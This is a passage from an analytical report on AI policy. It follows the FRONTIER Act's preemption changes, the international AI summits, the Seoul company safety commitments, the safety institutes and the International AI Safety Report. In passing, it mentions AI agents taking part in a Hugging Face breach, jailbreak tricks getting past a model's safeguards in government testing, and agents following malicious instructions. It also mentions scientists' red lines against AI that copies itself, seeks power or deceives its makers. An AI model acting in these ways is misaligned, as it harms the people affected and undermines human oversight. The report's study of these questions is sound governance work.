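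Obernolte and Trahan then spent seven weeks revising it. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft. In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Trahan says "we took their criticisms seriously and worked with them to address their concerns". Her office says the group endorsed the bill after the narrower preemption addressed its central objection.

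Legislators rarely credit advocates publicly with a change of text, as Trahan did with Public Knowledge. She had reason to be generous with credit because she was trying to recruit more supporters, and she might have narrowed the clause anyway, since many others had made the same complaint. Still, the timing is consistent with Public Knowledge's influence, and the change matches what the group requested.

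The Hugging Face breach is a weak alternative explanation for this revision. The sponsors' summary of the narrower clause has a file name dated 21 July, the same day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the breach. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, cited the breach when the bill was introduced, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The breach may have helped her argue for the bill, which was already written by then.

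Safety groups liked the revised bill but wanted more. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". In the same release, Encode's general counsel praised the sponsors but said important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Carson noted that preemption would begin immediately, although the market in private evaluators might take years to develop. The new preemption clause covered fewer subjects but would last longer, because the sponsors had dropped the three-year limit.

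### Why it became a floor in November

On 19 November Trahan released a new summary with floor preemption. Safety groups had asked for this months earlier. In June Carson complained that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a similar complaint from the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog that later signed the coalition letter. These complaints came early enough that they could have influenced her, but she and Obernolte had heard them before July and kept the ceiling, so pressure from the groups doesn't explain why she changed her mind four months later.

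The groups also share the credit with state politicians. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that Massachusetts legislators, including State Senator Michael Moore, warned Trahan in June that a federal framework could gut the state's consumer protections. Trahan represents part of Massachusetts, and its legislators would want to protect their own powers even if no safety group existed.

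The summer's incidents explain other parts of the rewrite better than they explain the floor. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. The run of break-ins by AI agents is an obvious reason for both changes, and could also be a reason to let states react to surprises faster than Congress can. But Obernolte knew about the same incidents and had not signed on to the changes by 1 December. Trahan was also worried about dangerous models before the summer. In a June article publicised by her office, she cited the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find thousands of software flaws.

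Public opinion favoured regulation. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". But a single poll cannot show that opinion shifted between July and November, and people who think AI is moving too fast may have no view on which level of government should regulate it. Republican sponsors also had voters who were worried about AI. If public opinion changed the clause, it probably did so through the election.

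The Democratic victory on 3 November is the explanation that best fits the timing, since Trahan released her summary 16 days later. While her party was in the minority, she needed Republican support to advance the bill in the House, and Obernolte had presented it as a national framework. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and can pass a bill there without him. Axios had suggested in June that if Democrats won the House, they would probably use their own AI framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. Lieu said on 9 November that he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking House post, the day before Trahan's summary appeared. She may have changed the clause so that the new majority would adopt her bill rather than write another.

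Most likely, the election victory left Trahan free to change the clause, and the groups and state legislators had already told her what to change it to. In that case, the groups influenced the text, but only after an event outside their control made their request easier to grant.

A draft from before 3 November that included floor preemption would count heavily against the election explanation, especially if it dated from the days after the coalition's letter. If the draft also used a signatory's unusual definition of "more protective", there would be a strong case that the wording came from the groups. Notes from Trahan's talks with Obernolte could show whether she had wanted a floor in July and given it up for his support. If she had, the election would have changed her bargaining power, and no group would have needed to persuade her.

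Some of the evidence will be public. If the bill's Republican co-sponsors accept the floor, the incidents or public opinion would become more plausible causes, because they affected both parties alike. If only Democrats accept it, the election would remain the better explanation.

### Appeals to slow down, and the reply

Researchers and laboratory staff also appealed directly to Congress in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, gave members a closed briefing. An expert of his standing can reach members who would have their staff meet an ordinary advocate. Closed briefings, like staff meetings, are hard for outsiders to assess.

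In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described scenarios in which automated systems could seize control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months. Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that the companies themselves admit there is a good chance that superintelligence would end human life. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the campaign group Irreplaceable, argued for a pause on the grounds that Congress is slow and needs time to write good laws.

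President Trump dismissed the people calling for a slowdown as "negative forces". He regards AI as essential to competition with other countries and to the stock market. In March the White House had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In February its officials had written to a Utah legislative leader that a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill then died in the state senate. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary in June and plans to bring the bill back.

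The objection in Congress is mainly about China. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee that received the FRONTIER Act, said in October that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that "China's not going to stop". Lieu agreed that slowing down was not an option, according to MeriTalk. Both still supported a kill switch, and Guthrie also opposed doing nothing.

Their objection is strong against a pause that only American companies would observe, but much weaker against the coalition's requests, since a company can keep training models while being audited. An audit might delay a release by weeks, but neither man said that this would let China take the lead. The two sides seem closer on emergency powers than one would expect from their argument about pauses.

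Industry groups focus on the cost of rules that differ from state to state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Over 90 percent of the saving therefore depends on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

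The association's narrower point, about conflicting legal requirements, is easier to accept. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a Washington panel on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He warned that small businesses would find such conflicts especially costly (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But the FRONTIER Act applies only to developers of the largest models, so a small company that merely uses AI would gain little from its preemption clause. Fiefia, on the same panel, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but let states keep their laws on children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

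### The White House accord

On 29 September, 13 days after the coalition's letter, Trump signed an accord on AI with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to measures such as internal and external safety audits. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

The accord resembles the coalition's request for independent evaluation, but compliance is voluntary. The coalition had warned in its letter that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A company that ignored the accord might be embarrassed but would not be fined, whereas a very large developer that refused an assessment under the FRONTIER Act could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation.

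An agreement among companies also does not amount to government standards, since each company could withdraw if the terms became inconvenient. It cannot set a legal minimum for state laws either, because only Congress can do that, by statute. The accord might still help the coalition later, because companies that have accepted outside auditors in principle will find it harder to argue that audits are unworkable. But companies could also cite the accord to argue that Congress need not act. It will be clearer which of these happens once a committee votes on compulsory audits.

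### Where the bills stood in early December

The FRONTIER Act gained some support in the autumn. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed Obernolte and five co-sponsors in early September, and Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Trahan had not yet published the text of her new version. Lieu was drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, with its own floor. He also wanted a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before the new Congress begins on 3 January. Any bill that has not passed by then expires and has to be reintroduced.

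More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not said whether he supported one.

The AI measures most likely to pass soon were export restrictions on computer chips. After a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, members of both parties pushed to add restrictions to the annual defence bill, with support from Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Many safety advocates want such restrictions too, but the two leaders seem to have come to agree more because of the scandal than because of the advocates' briefings.

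Safety rules will be harder to pass, even in a Democratic Congress. The party will have 56 senators, so it needs four Republicans to reach 60 votes. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that a bill must also survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

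Floor preemption could make those votes harder to win, since a single national rule is much of what Republican supporters stood to gain from the FRONTIER Act. Trahan may therefore have made a law less likely by moving closer to the coalition's requests. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which calls for protecting children and holding down electricity prices. He added that they might struggle to do so while convincing constituents that the legislation addressed all their concerns.

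## AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

While Congress debated rules for AI, dozens of governments endorsed declarations on AI at four international summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. None of the declarations is legally binding. Safety researchers had the most success at the first two summits, where governments acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or severe harm and 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing that risk. Later hosts had other priorities, and some of the companies missed the deadline for publishing their plans.

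### How outsiders can influence a summit

The host's choice of theme largely determines what delegates discuss. Britain published five objectives for Bletchley on 4 September 2023, two months before the meeting, and the first four were about the risks and safety of frontier AI. After that, anyone who wanted to discuss a topic such as biased welfare software had to argue against the published objectives.

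The host also chooses the guests. About 150 people attended Bletchley, including ministers, executives, academics and civil society representatives, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The summary lists eight topics that guests raised for later summits, including proposals that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it and that AI in critical infrastructure should have an "infallible off-switch". It doesn't name who raised them, so outsiders can't tell which guests had influence.

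Officials negotiate a summit's declaration before the leaders arrive. Two weeks before Bletchley, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). A version of the phrase appears in the final text. For the Paris summit, the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU governments began voting on the statement on 5 February 2025 and had all endorsed it by the next evening, four days before the summit opened. The day after the vote ended, Council officials circulated the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), changed only slightly in its title. An advocate who first objected in Paris would have had to persuade 27 governments to reopen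 a text they had just approved.

Side events are easier to get into than the summit. Before Bletchley, the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade group techUK all held discussions that informed the official programme. These gave more people a chance to speak to officials, though not to leaders.

Hosts also want something to announce, and advocates can use the summit date as a deadline. According to a government statement on the UK Parliament website, Britain encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before Bletchley. Seven did so on 27 October, five days before the summit began. The same deadline works for pledges unrelated to safety. In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced nearly €110 billion of private investment in French AI.

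### Why Britain chose safety as the theme

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI that described existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, only as "high impact, low probability". Three months later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety.

Researchers and laboratory heads had meanwhile been pressing the subject. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. All three executives signed the extinction-risk statement published six days later. Sunak announced the summit in early June, around the time of his first trip to the White House as prime minister. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at that time as "in a state of panic".

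These dates are consistent with the claim that the experts changed Sunak's mind, but also with his wish to give Britain a leading role in a new industry. He said in June that he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The government had announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April, before the meeting and the statement. Britain might have held some kind of AI summit even without the experts' influence.

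The experts probably had more influence on the theme. A government that mainly wanted to attract AI companies could have held an investment conference, as France partly did later. It would be unlikely to choose extinction as a subject unless somebody had persuaded it that the danger was real. If an internal proposal for a safety summit was written before 24 May, the three executives deserve less credit, but the researchers who had been warning since March deserve just as much.

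### How the four declarations compare

The wording and signatories for the first two summits come from the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Signatory counts for the later summits vary by source. For Paris, Business Standard (2025) lists 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61. For New Delhi, Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counts 88 countries, including the EU, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 countries and international organisations.

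| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | Safety of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | "Action", including investment, jobs and the environment | "Impact", especially wider access to AI |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 to 61 countries, the EU and the African Union; not the US or UK | 88 to 91 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China |
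| Wording on severe risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" from weapons or from AI that can "evade human oversight" | Safety is one of several general principles | Secure and trusted systems are one of seven pillars |
| Named commitments | Scientific report; state-led safety testing | Company safety frameworks; network of safety institutes; proposals on risk thresholds | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI; Coalition for Sustainable AI | Global AI Impact Commons, to spread useful applications |
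| Access for researchers and civil society | Some among about 150 guests; separate events beforehand | No figure | Among more than 1,000 participants | Researchers attended; no figure |

Ministers in Seoul described the dangers of AI in the most detail. They warned of models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and of models that could deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this plan as a first step towards global standards. The Paris statement contained general principles but no thresholds.

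China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but neither of the Seoul statements. It may have objected to the details or had diplomatic reasons unrelated to AI. Either way, the second-largest AI power did not sign the most specific text. Almost everyone signed in New Delhi, including the United States and Britain, which had both refused in Paris. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the New Delhi text as a set of voluntary principles. Governments agree more easily when they promise little, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of a summit's success.

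### The complaint that civil society was shut out

Shortly before Bletchley, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and academics wrote an open letter to Sunak. They complained that the summit was a closed event dominated by large technology companies and left out the workers and communities already affected by AI. They wanted governments to deal with present harms, such as unfair dismissal by an algorithm, before speculative ones.

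The summit included civil society guests and was preceded by other events, and the government said it had gathered feedback from hundreds of British stakeholders. But a consultation doesn't give a union the same chance to influence a summit as an executive gets by meeting the prime minister. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met him in May, before the government announced the summit's theme.

The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes the same complaint about AI policy in general in 2023 that Deborah Raji made about Congress. The Bletchley texts partly support it. In the declaration, governments called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important", but its closing agenda for future work covers only frontier risks. According to the chair's summary, many participants wanted governments to tackle present and future harms at the same time.

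Paris had over six times as many participants as Bletchley. Civil society organisations had a more prominent place there, and several signed the final statement. Safety researchers also attended, but governments paid less attention to their concerns than at Bletchley. Advocates' influence could depend more on whether the host shared their concerns than on how many of them attended.

### Why safety lost prominence

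Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* suggests that each summit reflected the character of its host. That explains much of the change between summits, since each host government set its own agenda and did not have to continue its predecessor's work.

France wanted to show that Europe could compete. Macron said in Paris that the region was "too slow" for investors and called for simpler regulation. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best, which strengthened the case for national champions. The French organisers also covered a wider range of risks, including job losses and energy use, so they could reasonably claim to have broadened the discussion of harm.

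India, the first country in the Global South to host the series (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), had a different reason. Many poorer countries have little AI of their own, and their governments may reasonably worry more about missing the benefits than about losing control of a model built abroad. The preamble to the New Delhi text, printed in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*, begins with the principle of "welfare for all, happiness of all". India's technology minister also announced more than $250 billion of infrastructure pledges, though Nolan's headline puts the figure at $200 billion. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* welcomed the shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

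Governments also changed in the two countries that had done most for the first summit. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and the United States then refused to sign the statement. Britain also refused, but its stated objection was that the text did too little on global governance and national security.

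The Paris summit dismayed many safety researchers. Amodei called it a "missed opportunity", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute voiced similar concerns. Their criticism is strongest on the work left unfinished at Seoul. Ministers there had said they hoped to have proposals on severe risk ready for the French summit, but the next host was free to drop the subject. A declaration on extinction might have attracted fewer countries, but 28, including France, India and China, had already accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley.

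### What companies promised in Seoul

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with firms from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, which gave them almost nine months. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight commitments. The first five cover how a company manages severe risks:

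- assess the risks of a model before deployment and, where appropriate, during training
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable
- explain which safeguards would keep the risk below those thresholds
- decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one
- keep improving these methods

The other three require a company to make staff responsible for the work, publish how it is carrying out the commitments, and explain how outsiders are involved in checking it.

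Suppose a company decides that a model would be intolerable if it enabled a biology graduate to do specialist work on a dangerous virus. The company then has to test for that ability and monitor how close each new model comes to it. If a model reaches it, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block the relevant questions. If no safeguard reduces the risk to a tolerable level, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model.

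This last promise goes further than anything governments agreed to at the summits, but each company chooses its own thresholds. A company could keep the promise by setting them so high that no model ever reached them. It could also change its approach if it published its reasons, and withhold commercially sensitive details from the public. No inspector checks the frameworks, and companies face no penalty for ignoring their own.

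According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Sunak said the commitments would ensure that leading companies were transparent and accountable. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in Tech Monitor but said governments would obviously have to add regulation.

### Which companies kept the promise

The evaluator METR counted 12 companies that had published a framework by March 2025. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, signed later. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials were still adding signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

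| When the company first published a framework | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Summer 2024 | Naver |
| February 2025, shortly before or during the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft only) |
| Not in METR's count of March 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

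The dates are good evidence that the Seoul pledge changed what some companies did. Six frameworks appeared within about a week of the deadline, and it is hard to think of another reason for companies in three countries to publish then. The pledge did not prompt the first three frameworks. Anthropic had published its policy in September 2023, before Bletchley, and the Seoul text resembles it in several respects. The summit therefore seems to have spread a practice that a few developers had already adopted.

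Six of the 16 missed the deadline by METR's count. This matters less for companies like Inflection AI, which had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed. It is harder to excuse for Mistral and Zhipu, which were still building advanced models.

Publishing a document was also easier than keeping the rest of the promise. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models and did not explain how the company would choose safeguards, as one of the eight commitments requires. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

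SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, assessed all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria in late 2025 and gave them scores from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. SaferAI's criteria are stricter than the Seoul text because they are based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. But the lack of clear conditions for a pause is a problem under the Seoul text too, because companies had agreed to define thresholds precisely enough for others to tell whether a model had crossed them.

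### The AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The British one grew out of the £100 million taskforce. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and had a budget of only $10 million in March 2024. Japan founded an institute in February 2024, and in Seoul ten countries and the EU agreed to work towards an international network. Canada and South Korea opened their institutes in November 2024. Australia followed a year later with a budget of A$29.9 million over four years.

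The summit deserves only part of the credit for the British and American institutes. Britain already had the taskforce and would probably have kept it in some form. The American institute dates from the same week as Biden's executive order on AI, and Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes it as a product of that order. The network is more closely tied to the summits because the governments agreed to it in Seoul.

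At Bletchley, the companies present agreed to support independent testing of their next models. By April 2024, many had still not given the British institute access to models before release, according to Politico. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to settle on common rules. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. In the Claude test, the American team found that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

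Such a test gives a government information it would otherwise have to get from the company. But the institutes had no power to stop a release, and Anthropic released the model. Outsiders can't judge whether the testing made the model safer without knowing what the company changed after seeing the results.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Observers took this as a sign that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. At Bletchley the government had promised the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control, so the change hurt the people who had complained in 2023 more than those who feared catastrophe.

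The American institute changed more. Its staff had planned to attend the Paris summit, but the new administration cancelled the trip. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The center's new tasks include resisting foreign regulation of American technology and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI, according to Investing News Network.

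The change was smaller than the new name suggests. The Center still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Those dangers were central to the Bletchley and Seoul texts. But its list of tasks does not mention AI that escapes human control, which ministers in Seoul had considered just as serious.

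The Center's published work reflects its new priorities. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The finding was useful for safety and also served an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

In October 2026 the administration renamed the body again, this time to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name probably had little to do with the Center's work, since Trump had ordered federal agencies the month before to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The administration also planned to move three of the Center's officials to the White House, where they might gain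 influence, but this would leave the Center with fewer experts to test models.

The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its members have continued to run tests together, including a July 2025 exercise on how to evaluate AI agents, especially for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity. Without shared methods, two institutes can test the same agent and reach different conclusions. Governments that disagree about regulation can still cooperate on methods, which may be why the network outlasted the summits' focus on safety.

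### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the programme and recruit participants. At CERN, many countries share the cost and results of research, a model that some researchers have long wanted for AI safety.

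The theme gives safety as much prominence as prosperity, more than it had in New Delhi. President Guy Parmelin has said that the summit will focus on international law and commonly accepted rules, and that smaller nations should organise so that a few powers do not control how the world governs AI (BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*). That emphasis may help safety advocates who want binding limits, but the United States might object, given its record in Paris.

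Researchers and civil society groups can take part in the "Road to Geneva" consultations and events before the summit. Those who want specific wording on severe risk will need to reach Swiss officials well before June, and then the other governments that negotiate the text. The United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, is already partnering with Switzerland, so advocates could start making their case for that summit too.

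## Scientists' reports, conferences and dialogues

Researchers can only try to persuade the governments that write summit declarations, but they do the writing in other projects, none of which obliges a government to act. In these projects, researchers review the evidence so that officials from different countries can start from the same facts, draft statements whose wording officials can borrow, and meet colleagues from rival states when official contact is poor.

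### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The governments at Bletchley Park wanted a shared account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the project, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), and the British AI safety institute provides its secretariat. Officials took some of the project's rules from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, according to a UK government press release. But Bengio has the final say over the text of the AI report, whereas governments approve the summary of an IPCC report line by line.

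The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes how it is written. The chair picks the writers and a group of senior advisers. Governments nominate the members of a separate panel, which comments on drafts. If panel members still disagree after discussing a passage, the chair decides, and those who object can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

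If a panel member thinks a sentence in the draft exaggerates how much AI could help a novice build a biological weapon, Bengio can keep it and print her objection below. Under the IPCC's procedure, her government could hold up a sentence in the summary until everyone accepted a new version. Bengio's method is faster and gives diplomats less room to weaken a finding. But no government has agreed to the result, so a minister who dislikes a finding can ignore it without breaking a commitment.

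Most editions of the International AI Safety Report have come out shortly before a summit. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The first full edition, by 96 experts, was due in late 2024 but came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates followed that autumn. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was published on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. More than 30 people wrote it, and the outside reviewers included developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

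Critics say such projects select people who already agree. Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and he appoints the writers. But his senior advisers for 2026 included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts many of the industry's claims. Narayanan's collaborator Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Critics have a stronger case against the choice of subjects. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition dropped these to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI, partly because a new UN panel would cover broader concerns. People who complained in 2023 that long-term dangers drew attention away from present harms could reasonably complain again, although the Report still has chapters on jobs, fraud and manipulation.

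The Report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. They don't say which risk governments should take. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* nevertheless presents the Report as advising governments and companies to combine several safeguards. The confusion is understandable, because anyone who wants a safe model can easily read the finding that several safeguards work better than one as advice.

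### What governments have done with the Report

Officials have given the Report plenty of attention. The British and Indian technology ministers both wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlighted "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises in advance what it will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. Scientists hope to supply shared wording of this kind. But Vaishnaw also linked safety to fair access to data and computing power, and the New Delhi declaration later that month gave more weight to that concern.

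Some of the attention is due to panel members, who are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's membership list. A summary such as *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), in which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names the Australian panel member, may therefore show only that this arrangement works as planned.

Governments and state media can also quote the Report selectively. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that it credited China with 24.2 percent of notable models in 2024 and highlighted the country's AI safety framework. Selective quotation may help explain why Beijing accepts a report on such a sensitive subject. The Report has been less acceptable to the United States, which withheld its support from the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues name China, India and the EU among those that nominated panel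 members for that edition, but not the United States.

The first edition appeared only a week before EU governments began voting on the Paris statement, so it had little chance to change the text. Negotiators could have read the interim version much earlier, but they still wrote little about severe risks.

It would be hard to prove that the Report influenced a law even if it had. The Report summarises others' published research, so it contains few unusual phrases or ideas that could be traced to it if they appeared in a law. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn companies' voluntary safety practices into legal duties. A legislator who copied one of these practices could have taken it from Anthropic's policy, which is older than even the interim Report. A record from an official who changed a draft because of the Report would be better evidence.

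The Report's clearest effect so far is on which experts policymakers listen to. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* describes a discussion between Alondra Nelson, one of the Report's senior advisers, and digital ministers, including Singapore's Josephine Teo. Bengio now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. He was already famous, but chairing the Report gave him two years of experience in the work the UN wanted done.

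### Chinese and Western scientists meet without their governments

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of track-two meetings, senior Chinese and Western scientists try to agree on how to prevent extreme risks from AI. Regular participants include Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, like Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Such meetings can be useful because scientists do not commit their governments to anything. They can try out a proposal that a diplomat would need authorisation to make, then tell officials at home how the other side reacted.

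The dates and themes below come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The contents of the Venice statement come from AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024).

| Meeting | What the scientists asked for | Next major official event |
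|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 18–20 October 2023 | Global action on AI safety | Bletchley Park summit, 1 November 2023 |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines that AI development should not cross | Seoul summit, May 2024 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety institutes, emergency planning, independent audits and research on verification | US-China statement on nuclear weapons and AI, November 2024 |
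| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Action on AI that does not share human goals, and international cooperation | World AI Conference, Shanghai, from 26 July 2025 |

The Beijing statement was the most specific. Its red lines ruled out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, or deceive the people who made them. In Venice the scientists discussed how a government could tell whether a developer had crossed a red line. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system stays within the limits, while an international body would coordinate the standards.

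The timing limits how much influence these meetings could have had. Britain had set the objectives for Bletchley six weeks before the scientists met at Ditchley Park, and was already negotiating the declaration's wording around the time they arrived. The Shanghai meeting ended the day before Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference. In his speech, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes, Li called for a global framework "that has broad consensus as soon as possible". His staff had almost certainly finished the speech before the scientists finished their statement.

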